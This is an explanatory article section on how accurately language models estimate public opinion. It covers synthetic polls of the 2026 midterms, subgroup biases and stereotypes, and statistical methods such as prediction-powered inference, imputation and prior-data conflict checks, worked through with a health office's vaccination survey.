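THESEUS was off by 6.6 points for the whole population, but by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. It pulled every group towards an even split, so errors for opposing parties partly cancelled in the overall figure. For example, if 10% of Democrats and 86% of Republicans approve of a president, and the parties are equally large, overall approval is 48%. A model that estimates 24% and 74% is off by 14 and 12 points for the two parties, but its overall estimate of 49% is only one point too high. An analyst who checked only the overall estimate would miss the group errors.

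According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the company's first test came within 4 points of the overall results on frequently asked political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic and human polls with actual votes in the US midterms of November 2026. For each of 14 states with competitive races, researchers drew 1,000 simulated voters from a table of 21 million combinations of traits. They had calibrated the table to the 2024 election results and to national party identification figures for 2026. GPT-6-sol then estimated the probability that each simulated voter would support each candidate.

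Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. The table shows how both did against the preliminary returns. An error on the margin between two candidates is twice the error on one candidate's share, so an 8.3-point error on the margin is an error of about 4 points on a share.

| Result for 14 Senate races | Synthetic polls | Polling averages |
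|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error without that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 | 10 |
| Worth in respondents | 145 | 244 |

The third and fifth rows follow from the others. The mean squared error is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the remaining error, and the lean accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the two methods. All 14 races took place in one political climate, and a single national shift may have caused much of the lean in both methods, so the election is weaker evidence than 14 separate tests would be about which method is better. The difference in winners is one race.

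The election predictions were worth 145 respondents, far more than the 49 that the best model reached on new poll questions. Elections are unusually easy to predict because past votes reveal a lot about how a state will vote next. The simulated voters already included information from the 2024 results, so a fairer measure of GPT-6-sol's contribution would be how much it improved on a forecast that repeated those results. Reliance on the 2024 results may also explain part of the Republican lean, if opinion had moved towards the Democrats since then.

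The polling averages were only as informative as a random sample of 244 respondents, although such averages usually combine interviews with thousands of people. The formula for sampling error leaves out other sources of error. Opinion can change in five weeks, people who answer polls differ from those who don't, and bogus respondents cause serious data problems in some polls, according to Pew Research Center.

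The synthetic polls can still be useful as a prior even though they were less accurate than the real polls, because adding a less accurate source can improve a forecast. If the two methods' errors were uncorrelated apart from their leans, the best weighted average would give the synthetic polls a weight of 29% and have a typical error of 5.9 points, compared with 6.4 for the real polls alone. But both methods could easily have misjudged the same candidates. If their errors, after removing the leans, had a correlation above about 0.62, the synthetic polls should get no weight.

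### A large Democratic margin for the House

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, simulated one week of polling for the 2026 House elections and erred in the opposite direction. They gave their simulated voters biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. The simulation then followed several steps, modelled on how people answer survey questions, to determine whether each voter would vote and for whom. The researchers used multilevel regression and poststratification to turn the answers into national and district estimates.

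The Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Simulated voters with only demographic traits had been less favourable to the Democrats than the polls were, so the additions moved the estimate towards the polls but overshot them by 10 points. Voters who received news produced a larger Democratic margin than those who relied on memory, although this difference was very uncertain.

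The comparison is with polls, not votes. If the House polls leaned towards Republicans by 3.8 points, as the early Senate polls did, the simulated margin would have been about 6 points too Democratic instead of 10. Either way, an analyst could not have improved both midterm simulations by shifting them towards the same party. The direction of the error depended on the model, the simulated people and the information they received.

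### Candidate favourability in 2024

Models can also show political bias when they aren't simulating a person. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, used a collection of answers that models gave nearly every day during the 2024 presidential campaign. The prompts asked what percentage of voters would have a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the exit poll after the election, and gave the models no person to imitate. Parikh and colleagues compared the answers with five national polls of between 1,023 and 2,496 people each.

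All nine model configurations in the Harris comparison overestimated how favourably voters saw Harris. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the average poll. A random sample of 17 people would typically have an error of 12 points on a nearly even question. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted well above 80%, an error that would be large even for a sample of three. The errors for Trump were smaller, about 5 to 10 points, and differed in direction.

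These figures are averages over the whole campaign, and single answers could be quite different. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42% would view Harris favourably. Web access did not consistently reduce the errors. Some models refused to make predictions about the election, so the results cover only the models that gave percentages. The questions were about future voters, while three of the polls covered all adults, but this difference is unlikely to explain a 30-point error.

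The models are now old, and the best current ones are probably much more accurate at estimating an overall percentage. Still, there is no reason to expect that averaging the nine configurations would have fixed the Harris figure, because all nine were wrong in the same direction.

### Who writes and whom others write about

Models may misjudge some groups because some people write much more of the training text than others. A model may then treat the opinions of frequent writers as typical. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that models' answers tend to reflect the views of people with more education and higher status, and represent minority groups less accurately.

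*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found a similar pattern in three leading models. It compared answers from simulated groups with real answers to ten US and Canadian surveys, on topics including health, crime, politics and education. The models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. On specific questions, differences between groups in access to services and other parts of daily life also disappeared from the simulated answers. Such experiences may appear less often in text than opinions do.

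Giving every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. Plečko and colleagues had found the same for national shares. A model's estimates of how a group differs can therefore make a good overall estimate worse.

The regional differences in worth also fit this explanation, since models did best for countries with a large presence online. But none of these studies measured how changing the training text affects the estimates. People with less education may also hold views further from the average, which would make any estimate close to that average less accurate for them. And a shortage of text probably doesn't explain Pew's large errors on Republicans, who write a great deal and are often written about.

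### Stereotypes and missing variety

People writing about a group tend to emphasise what sets it apart. A report on young voters, for example, is more likely to mention the issues on which they disagree with their parents than the many on which they agree. A model trained on such reports may exaggerate the gap between the two generations and underestimate how much young people disagree with each other.

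The evidence for the second error is stronger. Gong and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with a survey of about 60,000 Americans on 84 policy questions. They divided people into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. In one method, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of each group. In the other, it gave each group's whole distribution of answers in a single call.

The simulated individuals agreed with each other far too much. On average, the standard deviation of their answers was too low and that of the stated distributions was too high, but the simulated individuals' error was ten times as large. The stated distributions also had a more accurate mean for 73% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. GPT-4o mini's training data may have included summaries of the survey, which came out before the training cutoff, but both methods would have had that advantage.

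In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues asked an older model, ChatGPT 3.5, to adopt the traits of real survey respondents and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the individual ratings varied much less. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of earlier studies, 48% of the regression coefficients estimated from these ratings were wrong, and some had the wrong sign. An analyst who took priors for coefficients from such data could start by assuming an effect in the wrong direction.

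Gaps between groups are harder to predict. Pew's twins exaggerated them, and so did GPT-4o mini in an early Verasight test. In that test, the model overstated Black adults' disapproval of Trump by 15 points, according to the technology news site Futurism. In the 2026 Senate test, however, the gaps between groups of simulated voters were smaller than in the CNN Voter Poll. The simulated voters got the direction of most gaps right, with a correlation of 0.79, and did worst for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Ratto found that models exaggerated gaps on some topics, shrank them on others, and rarely identified which groups differed most.

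Some of this inconsistency may come from how researchers turn a model's knowledge into answers. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. If researchers take the model's most likely answer for each person, the groups come out at 100% and 0%. If they instead use the model's probabilities, and those are closer to 50% than the true rates, the gap shrinks. The Senate test used probabilities, which could explain why its gaps were too small.

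### Training that favours one answer

After a model has learned from text, developers train it further to give answers that people rate highly, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback. The raters' views may differ from the public's, and the training can also make a model give one answer much more consistently.

Greater consistency could produce both of Pew's patterns. Suppose a model has learned the true share of each answer, but the extra training makes its probabilities proportional to the fourth power of those shares. For a group with 60% support, the model would estimate 0.6⁴/(0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), or 84%. For a group with 40% support, it would estimate 16%, so a real gap of 20 points would become 67 points. But if the true shares are 95% and 85%, both estimates would be nearly 100%, and the real gap of 10 points would almost disappear. The same training can therefore exaggerate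 one gap and hide another, without any stereotype about either group.

The evidence that human feedback causes these errors is limited. *AI-generated survey data* reports that Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 with Pew surveys in 2023 and found that training on human feedback made the models' opinions less like the public's. The earlier results from Jang and colleagues and from Plečko and colleagues conflict on whether later training does harm. Such training may change the answers a model gives in conversation without removing its knowledge of how opinion varies.

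### Patients who look realistic one at a time

An audit of simulated mental-health patients shows that a model can treat gaps by income, race and sex differently. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, asked four inexpensive models to answer as people from 120 groups, defined by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Each model answered 30 times for each group under each of two prompt styles, for a total of 28,800 responses. One prompt resembled a clinician's intake form, and the other was a description in the patient's own words.

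The main measure was the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 24. Keough compared the simulated scores with real ones from NHANES. The models overestimated the average for every group with a reliable benchmark, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. The real average for adults was about 3, so the simulated averages were at least twice the real ones. About 18% of simulated patients reached the threshold for considering treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Hobor and colleagues reported the opposite error for health conditions, where the guesses were too low.

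The gaps between groups are more informative, because an error that raises every score equally cancels out. The table's figures are differences between the averages Keough gives for each group.

| Difference in average PHQ-8 score | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.14 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.04 |
| Asian minus White | −0.75 | −1.07 |
| Women minus men | +0.94 | +0.84 |
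| Low income minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

The models got the difference between women and men about right, did not reproduce the small differences between Black, Hispanic and White people, and more than doubled the difference by income. Part of the income error arose because the prompts described low-income people as enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and real low-income people with Medicaid score higher than low-income people overall. Using the Medicaid group as the benchmark raises the real gap to 3.29 points, which the models still exaggerated by about 44%. For both the Black–White and Hispanic–White gaps, two of the four models produced a smaller gap, and the other two removed or reversed it.

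The high overall scores are less clear evidence of bias. A model may reasonably predict more symptoms than average for someone answering a psychiatric questionnaire, although Keough's instructions specified scores typical of the demographic group. Depression also rose after most of the benchmark data were collected. Using 2021–2023 figures reduced the errors by 0.9 to 1.3 points but did not remove any of them.

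Reading the individual cases would not have revealed these problems. A diagnosis of depression requires either low mood or loss of interest, and only 2.7% of the simulated patients with high scores broke this rule, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. The patients were individually realistic, but too many had serious symptoms. When the model answered the same prompt again, a third of patients also moved to a different severity category.

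Keough found that the error for a combination of race, gender identity, income and relationship status was not the sum of the errors for each trait. Correcting for each trait separately therefore still left an error of about 0.4 points for particular combinations, which is larger than the real difference between Black and White people.

### How an exaggerated gap reaches the smallest group

A model's error about a group distorts the final estimate most when there are few interviews to correct it. Suppose the health office interviews 40 people in towns and 10 in villages. True support for compulsory vaccination is 50% in towns and 40% in villages, but the model estimates 55% and 25%, which triples the gap. The office gives each estimate the weight of 20 respondents, and the interviews happen to match the true shares.

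For towns, the posterior mean is (20 + 11)/(40 + 20), or 52%. For villages, it is (4 + 5)/(10 + 20), or 30%. The estimated gap is about 22 points, more than twice the real gap, and nearly all of the error is in the village estimate. The table applies the pooling formula to larger numbers of village interviews.

| Interviews in villages | Posterior mean if 40% say yes | Error remaining from the model |
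|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.0% | 10 points |
| 40 | 35.0% | 5 points |
| 200 | 38.6% | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 39.7% | 0.3 points |

Even this prior improves a single estimate for villages on average. Ten interviews alone have a typical error of 15.5 points because of chance, and adding the prior reduces it to 11.3. But the prior can make a general conclusion about the group much worse, because chance errors in different surveys tend to cancel, while an error that the model always makes does not. If the office averaged the results for ten similar questions, each put to a different ten villagers, the typical error would be about 5 points with the interviews alone and about 10 with the model's prior.

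The office could also give the model too much weight if it set the weight from the model's accuracy on whole populations. An answer that misses by 15 points should count as only about 11 respondents here. If the office instead used 49, the best model's weight on new polls, the prior would make the estimate for villages worse than the interviews alone once it had 19 or more interviews there. The office should measure the weight separately for small groups, or first give the model the overall survey result, which greatly improved subgroup estimates in tests by Bang and colleagues.

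### Where models track opinion well

The best results come from questions whose answers are easy to predict from familiar facts. *AI-generated survey data* cites a 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues that found correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between GPT-3's predicted votes and real votes in three US presidential elections. The voter descriptions given to GPT-3 included party, and most supporters of a party vote for its candidate. GPT-3 failed for independents, the group whose votes are hardest to predict from party. The Senate simulation of 2026 also did badly for independents, although it used a far newer model.

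Frequent polling also seems to help. THESEUS was most accurate on presidential approval and the generic ballot, which pollsters ask about constantly. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found an error of 11.3 points on immigration attitudes, and upgrading to GPT-5 did not reliably improve the results. But frequent polling does not guarantee accuracy, since the models with web access still overestimated Harris's favourability despite the many polls on her in 2024.

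The results also depend on how the model is asked. Bang and colleagues obtained their high worths by asking for percentages directly, while Pew simulated individuals, so the two sets of results are compatible. Even if it asks for percentages directly, the health office should expect a larger error than in the best political results, because nurses' vaccination in one region is a far less familiar topic than presidential approval.

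## Statistical methods that correct a model with human data

When the health office uses a model's answer as a prior, some of the model's error ends up in the estimate. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, instead has the model predict how individual people would answer. It then uses the interviews to measure the average error of those predictions and remove it. The estimates are right on average however bad the predictions are, as long as the people interviewed are a random sample.

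### Adding the average error back

Besides its 50 interviews, the office needs a large file that lists traits such as age, education and occupation for many people in the region. The file doesn't need to contain their views on vaccination, so a census extract would do. The model makes a prediction f for every person in the file and for every person interviewed, whose real answer is y. The estimate is

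(average of f in the file) + (average of y − f in the interviews).

If both groups are random samples of the same population, the average of f differs between them only by chance. The two f terms therefore cancel on average and leave the average of y, which the office wants to know.

Suppose half the region's adults are over 50. Of these, 70% support compulsory vaccination for nurses, compared with 30% of younger adults, so the true share is 50%. The model gives every older adult a 50% chance of saying yes and every younger adult a 10% chance. Its average over a file of 10,000 people is 30%, which is 20 points too low. By chance, the office interviews 30 older and 20 younger adults, and 21 of the older and 6 of the younger ones say yes, or 54% overall. The model's predictions for these 50 people average 34%, which is 20 points below their actual answers. Adding 20 points to the model's 30%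 average for the full file gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

The same sum can be written as 54% + (30% − 34%). The office starts from its own result and subtracts 4 points because it happened to interview too many people who were likely to say yes. Adding 10 points to every one of the model's predictions would not change the estimate. The method therefore relies only on the predicted differences between people and ignores the predicted overall level of support, which is what a prior uses.

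*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) connects this formula to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians were already studying in the 1970s. Pollsters also have simpler tools for the same job. In this example, weighting the two age groups equally would give 50% without any model. A language model is worth using only if it combines many traits better than ordinary weighting does.

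### Why the model has to predict individuals

With N people in the file and n interviews, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

The first term is tiny if the file is large. The second is smaller than the usual sampling variance, Var(y)/n, only if the model's errors vary less than the answers. In the example, Var(y) is 0.25 and Var(y − f) is 0.21, so the typical error falls from 7.1 to 6.5 points, which is about what 60 interviews would give without the model.

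If half the population would say yes, a model that gave everyone a 50% chance of saying yes would predict the average exactly and make an excellent prior. But it would not improve the corrected estimate, because subtracting the same number from every answer leaves the variation unchanged.

If the predictions are on the right scale, n interviews combined with them are as informative as n/(1 − R²) interviews alone, where R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. An R² of 0.1 is equivalent to 11% more interviews, and an R² of 0.4 is equivalent to 67% more.

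Models often exaggerate the differences between groups, which can make the correction harmful. If the model predicted that every older adult would say yes and every younger one no, Var(y − f) would be 0.30, and the 50 interviews would be worth only about 42. The remedy is to multiply every prediction by a weight λ, which turns the estimate into

(average of y in the interviews) + λ × (average of f in the file − average of f in the interviews).

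With a large file, the best λ is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f. Here it is 0.4, the real gap of 40 points divided by the predicted gap of 100, and it restores the full gain. If the predictions are uncorrelated with y, the best λ is zero, and the estimate then uses only the interviews. The office has to estimate λ from its interviews, so a small sample may give a poor value.

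Individual answers are hard to predict. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the demographic traits of Taiwanese voters and their answers to 28 survey questions, then asked the models to predict their answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for both a regression that used only demographic traits and always guessing the most common answer. A random forest trained on about 960 people from the same survey reached 58%. A census file contains only demographic traits, so the office should expect a small gain.

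### How many interviews the correction saves

Wei and Zhu estimated the gains for 83 questions from two large US surveys, 37 on opinions and social life and 46 on health. Their file was the American Community Survey, which covers more than 3 million people. They compared language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ordinary machine-learning methods trained on real answers to the same questions.

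For estimating averages, the trained methods helped as much as adding 10% to 12% more respondents on the health questions and about 7% more on the others. The best language model helped as much as adding under 3% more on both. That equals about 100 extra people in the opinion survey of 3,544 respondents, and would equal one or two in the office's 50 interviews. Gains for regression coefficients were usually smaller.

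However, the trained methods need earlier answers to the same question, and the office's question may be new. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's real answers, about as well as predictions from a method trained on 1,000 respondents. One trained on 100 respondents reached only 0.33. Self-rated health is unusually easy to predict, but the result suggests that a language model is most useful before much data exists.

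*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of producing predictions, using three small open models and GPT-4o mini. The models predicted average daily calorie intake in NHANES and the average answers to two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. Each correction used 100 real answers. The first two columns of numbers show the average error as a percentage of the true value. The last two show how much the correction changed the effective number of respondents, as a range from the worst of the three questions to the best.

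| Source of the predictions | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected with tuned λ | Change in respondents, λ = 1 | Change in respondents, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the survey's earlier waves | 35% | 2.8% | −62% to −17% | +1% to +3% |
| Fine-tuned on other survey data | 86% | 3.5% | −73% to −14% | +1% to +2% |
| Prompted with demographic traits | 56% | 4.3% | −51% to −22% | +3% to +6% |
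| Prompted with a persona based on past answers | 51% | 5.4% | −61% to −20% | +1% to +14% |

Nearly all of the fall in error comes from the 100 real answers. If answers to the living-standards question, which had an average of 3.16, have a standard deviation of about 1.2, the average of 100 answers alone would typically be off by about 4%. The last column better measures what the models added. The 14% gain was for calorie intake, where the personas drew on what the same people had eaten on another day, and few population files contain such data.

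The λ = 1 column shows what happens without tuning. In the worst case, 100 real answers became worth only 27.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples, in this case real survey answers. An analyst can't use the same answers for both fine-tuning and the correction, because a model's errors are misleadingly small on people whose answers it was trained on. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers between the two uses, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. Using a larger share for fine-tuning tended to make the estimate more precise but less accurate.

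A correction for the whole population can also be wrong for a group within it. In estimates of calorie intake, one such correction reduced a fine-tuned model's error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. To get a figure for one group, the office should measure the model's error within that group, which requires enough interviews with its members.

### Mixed subjects designs

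David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon brought prediction-powered inference to sociology in 2025 as the mixed subjects design, which combines human participants with a larger number of model predictions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why accurate predictions can't simply replace human participants. As with the THESEUS digital twins, errors can cancel in the overall average and still distort a comparison between groups. The paper cites a simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which 90% of the model's labels were correct, yet a regression on those labels gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

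In an experiment, the researcher corrects the averages for the treatment and control groups, then subtracts one from the other. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows how to divide a budget of $5,000 when a participant costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The package recommends 970 participants and predictions for 7,500 other people. This design has an expected standard error of 0.043, compared with 0.060 for 1,000 participants and no predictions. It is as precise as an experiment with about 1,900 participants without predictions.

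Real gains would be much smaller, because the predictions in this example are the participants' own answers with random noise added, and their correlations with those answers are about 0.77 and 0.64. In real demonstrations, according to Jessica Hullman's *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), the effective sample grew by at most about 15%, even with far more predictions than people. Hullman attributes this partly to how noisy human behaviour is. These small gains are consistent with the correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found between predicted and real treatment effects, because a model can predict the size of an effect exactly without predicting which participants will give high or low answers, and only predicting those differences makes the corrected estimate more precise.

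### Filling in skipped questions

In many surveys, participants skip some of the questions. Analysts can keep these people in the analysis by imputing, or filling in, their missing answers. Using the most likely answer for each person makes the completed data vary too little and the uncertainty intervals too narrow. Multiple imputation instead draws several plausible values for each missing answer, analyses each completed dataset separately and combines the results. The final interval is wider when the results differ between datasets.

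Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, deleted half the answers to 140 Pew opinion questions, with 500 respondents per question. They then imputed the missing answers and estimated how strongly each opinion was related to political ideology. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the value from the full data. The language model is OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In one version, it received the answers of 100 similar respondents.

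| Method | Answers missing at random | Missing answers depend on ideology | Missing answers depend on the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out people with missing answers | 96% | 91% | 89% |
| Language model, no examples | 76% | 65% | 78% |
| Language model, 100 examples | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Predictive mean matching | 96% | 95% | 88% |

Predictive mean matching is a standard method that fills in each missing answer with the real answer of a respondent who has a similar predicted value. With 100 examples, the language model's typical error was slightly smaller than this method's, but its intervals were too narrow. The model also needed at least hundreds of times as much computing power. Holtdirk and colleagues recommend established multiple imputation as the default.

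They also found that an imputation method's accuracy in predicting individual answers was a poor guide to whether it would give the best regression results. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which simulated samples can match the real answers to each question separately but combine those answers in unrealistic ways.

### Comparing a correction with a prior

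A prior adds as much precision as a fixed number of extra respondents would, while a correction adds as much as a percentage increase in the number of interviews. The table uses the gain of 23 respondents that Bang and colleagues measured on older surveys, and the gains from Wei and Zhu. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different models and questions.

| Real interviews | Respondents added by a prior worth 23 | Added by a correction, best language model (2.8%) | Added by a correction, best trained method (12.2%) |
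|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | no estimate possible | no estimate possible |
| 50 | 23 | 1 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 28 | 122 |
| 5,000 | 23 | 140 | 610 |

On these figures, a correction with a language model starts to help more than the prior at about 800 interviews, and a correction with a trained method does so at about 190. With 50 interviews, the health office would gain much more from a prior.

The prior is also riskier than the correction. If the model is 20 points off on this question, a prior with the weight of 23 respondents moves the estimate about 6 points in the wrong direction on average. A corrected estimate has no such bias, and its intervals have approximately the intended coverage if the random sample is reasonably large. Wei and Zhu warn that very small samples can make the correction unstable and the intervals unreliable. In a simulation with samples of roughly 7,800 people,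 they found almost no bias in the corrected estimates but did not measure coverage.

The two approaches also offer different kinds of coverage, which *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) distinguishes. A prior whose width comes from the model's past errors can have 95% coverage on average over many similar questions and still miss badly on this one. The same is true of intervals widened by conformal prediction. The corrected interval's coverage applies to this particular question, over the random samples the office could have drawn.

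An analyst can also combine a prior, which uses the model's knowledge of the overall level, with a correction, which uses its knowledge of how people differ. With a random sample, the corrected estimate is unbiased however wrong the model is about the level, so the pooling formula still applies. If a correction makes 50 interviews as informative as 60, pooling the result with a model worth 23 interviews gives an estimate worth about 83. However, the combined estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, because the prior can pull it towards a wrong answer.

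### When the interviews are biased

Suppose people who trust the health service are more likely to agree to an interview, so that support among respondents is 10 points too high in both age groups. The interviews would then put support at about 60% when the true figure is 50%. The correction can't remove this error, because it adjusts the model's predictions to match the respondents' answers. With 50 interviews, the 95% interval would run from about 48% to 72% and still contain the true figure, but with 1,000 it would run from 57% to 63% and miss it.

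The correction does help if the sample is biased only on traits that the model uses well. If 45 of the 50 respondents were over 50, but the people in each age group were otherwise typical, the model's average error would be the same for the respondents as for the population, so the estimate would still be right on average. Ordinary weighting by age would have the same effect.

The file can also introduce errors. It has to describe the same population as the survey and record traits in the same way, or the prediction terms will not cancel. Wei and Zhu compared corrected estimates with the surveys' own averages, without weighting either, and found that a tenth of the differences were about 0.24 standard deviations or more. Chance alone would rarely produce differences that large in surveys with thousands of respondents, so the corrected estimates depend heavily on how well the file and the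 survey match.

A prior can offset the bias in a sample only by luck. If the model's estimate is 30% and has the weight of 23 respondents, it lowers the 60% from 50 interviews to 50.5%, which is close to the true figure. If the model's estimate is 70%, it raises the result to 63%. With 1,000 interviews, the 30% prior would lower the result only to 59.3%, leaving most of the bias in place. The office could also misjudge the prior's weight if it measured the model's past errors against surveys with the same bias. Robust mixtures don't solve this, because they reduce a prior's weight when it differs from the interviews, even if the interviews are wrong.

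Another option is to fine-tune a model on the biased sample and rely on the model's general knowledge to predict the people the sample leaves out. Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, using a survey about the 2017 German federal election. They fine-tuned small Llama models on only one group (students, residents of Thuringia, or unemployed people), then predicted the votes of a random fifth of all respondents.

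After training on students, who were 6% of the respondents, the two larger Llama models estimated the parties' vote shares considerably better than standard machine-learning methods and models without fine-tuning. After training on respondents from Thuringia, the largest Llama model predicted individual votes best, but its estimates of the vote shares were only about as good as those of a standard method. Both methods overestimated the conservative CDU/CSU and underestimated the Greens. Fine-tuning did not help when the training data came from unemployed people, who were only 2% of the respondents. In that case, GPT-4o without training on the survey did best.

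Fine-tuning can therefore make a biased sample more useful, but the students' answers can't be used to check the model's predictions for pensioners. The researchers could measure the remaining error only because they also had a random sample of all the respondents. If the health office can reach only one kind of person, it could spend part of its budget on a small random sample to find out whether the model's predictions are far off for everyone else. The sample could serve this purpose even if it were too small to give a precise estimate by itself.

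## Estimates made without data, and data counted twice

Suppose the health office cannot afford any interviews. It then has no data to update the prior, so the posterior is the same as the prior. If the office gives the model's 30% the weight of 23 respondents, its final estimate is 30%, with a typical error of about 10 points.

The office can't tell from the model's record on other questions whether 30% is a good answer or a very bad one. Methods that use data to discount a prior also stop working when there are no data. A robust mixture that starts with 50% on a firm prior and 50% on a flat one keeps those weights, and every λ in a power prior fits an empty dataset equally well.

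The office would also get no warning if opinion had changed. If an outbreak in a local hospital raised support from 30% to 55% last month, a model with an earlier training cutoff would still give 30%, with the same stated confidence. It can be hard to tell how old a model's information is. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench* tests models on time-sensitive questions to find the dates after which their accuracy drops. These dates often differ from developers' declared cutoffs by months or years, and many models have several partial cutoffs.

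### Planning a study

When there is no data yet, the safest use of a model's prior is to plan how to collect some. To estimate a share p with a margin of error of ±e at 95% confidence, a survey needs about 1.96² × p(1−p)/e² respondents. For a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 323 people if the model estimates the share at 30%, and 385 under the cautious assumption of 50%. Relying on the model would save only 62 interviews, and if the true share turned out to be 40%, the margin would widen only to 5.3 points.

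Experiments are much more sensitive to a wrong guess, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. With opinion about evenly split, a standard test needs about 610 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect, and about 2,450 per group for a 4-point effect. If a model predicts 8 points and the real effect is 4, the office would recruit 610 people per group and have only a 29% chance of detecting the effect.

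*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing consensus that researchers should use simulated experiments only for exploratory work, such as predicting effect sizes before a larger study. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects in the social experiments described earlier, so even this use requires a correction based on past experiments.

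### A new epidemic

Acting on a prior alone is easiest to justify when a decision can't wait for data, as with a new disease. Go, Qian and Yoon tested this approach in *Enabling Robust Epidemic Control via LLM-Elicited Causal Discovery*, using a simulated epidemic with no current data. A language model supplied a diagram of causes and effects and a pool of plausible scenarios, which a control program used to decide how strongly to apply five measures other than drugs or vaccines.

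When the program followed a plan fixed in advance, the language model's prior led to 25.8% fewer infections than a flat Beta(1,1) prior, which is a weak baseline. A prior based on published research gave better-calibrated recommendations for the strength of the measures. The simulated epidemic also had no random variation, so the benefit in a real outbreak could be very different.

Keeping the whole pool of scenarios worked better than reducing it to a single point. Go and colleagues treat disagreement within the pool as a measure of uncertainty, though this misses any error the scenarios share. The project's page, *LLM-Elicited Priors for Model Predictive Control*, describes the aim as providing a prior that later data can update, rather than replacing the data.

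### A check with 30 interviews

Even a small pilot survey can expose a very bad prior. Suppose the model's prior is Beta(12,28), which has a mean of 30% and the weight of 40 respondents. Before a pilot with 30 people, the office can calculate how probable each number of yes answers is according to the prior. This is called the prior predictive distribution. Its mean is 30 × 0.3 = 9, and its variance is

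n × m(1−m) × (α+β+n)/(α+β+1) = 30 × 0.21 × 70/41 = 10.8,

where m is the prior mean. The standard deviation is therefore 3.3. It would be 2.5 if the office were certain that the share was 30%, and the rest comes from the prior's own uncertainty.

If 20 people say yes, that is 11 more than expected, or about 3.4 standard deviations. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, add up the probabilities of all results that are no more probable than the observed one. Here the sum is 0.2%. In their example, which uses a Beta(5,20) prior, the sum is 0.01% when 9 of 10 people say yes and 74% when 1 of 10 does.

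An office that skipped the check would get a Beta(32,38) posterior. Its 95% credible interval, 34% to 57%, excludes the 67% found in the pilot.

The pilot is much less likely to expose a moderate error. The table shows how often the check would give a value below 5%, a common threshold, for different true shares.

| True share | Chance that the check raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1% |
| 40% | 10% |
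| 50% | 43% |
| 67% | 96% |

An error of 10 points, typical of a good model, would usually pass. A vague prior also passes easily, and a flat one can never fail. Penn (2026) therefore suggests reading the result as a degree of surprise. Penn's *bayprior*, a software package for justifying priors in clinical trials, converts a p-value into bits with the formula −log₂(p), so 0.2% becomes 9 bits, which is as surprising as nine heads in a row. The package also reports four other measures of conflict, but five warnings are not much more informative than one because, as Penn points out, all the measures depend on the same distance between prior and data.

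A check can fail even when the prior is right. If the office recruited all 30 people at a vaccination clinic, the pilot could be the problem. Evans and Moshonov advise first checking the assumptions about how the data arose, and looking for a conflict with the prior only if those assumptions are reasonable.

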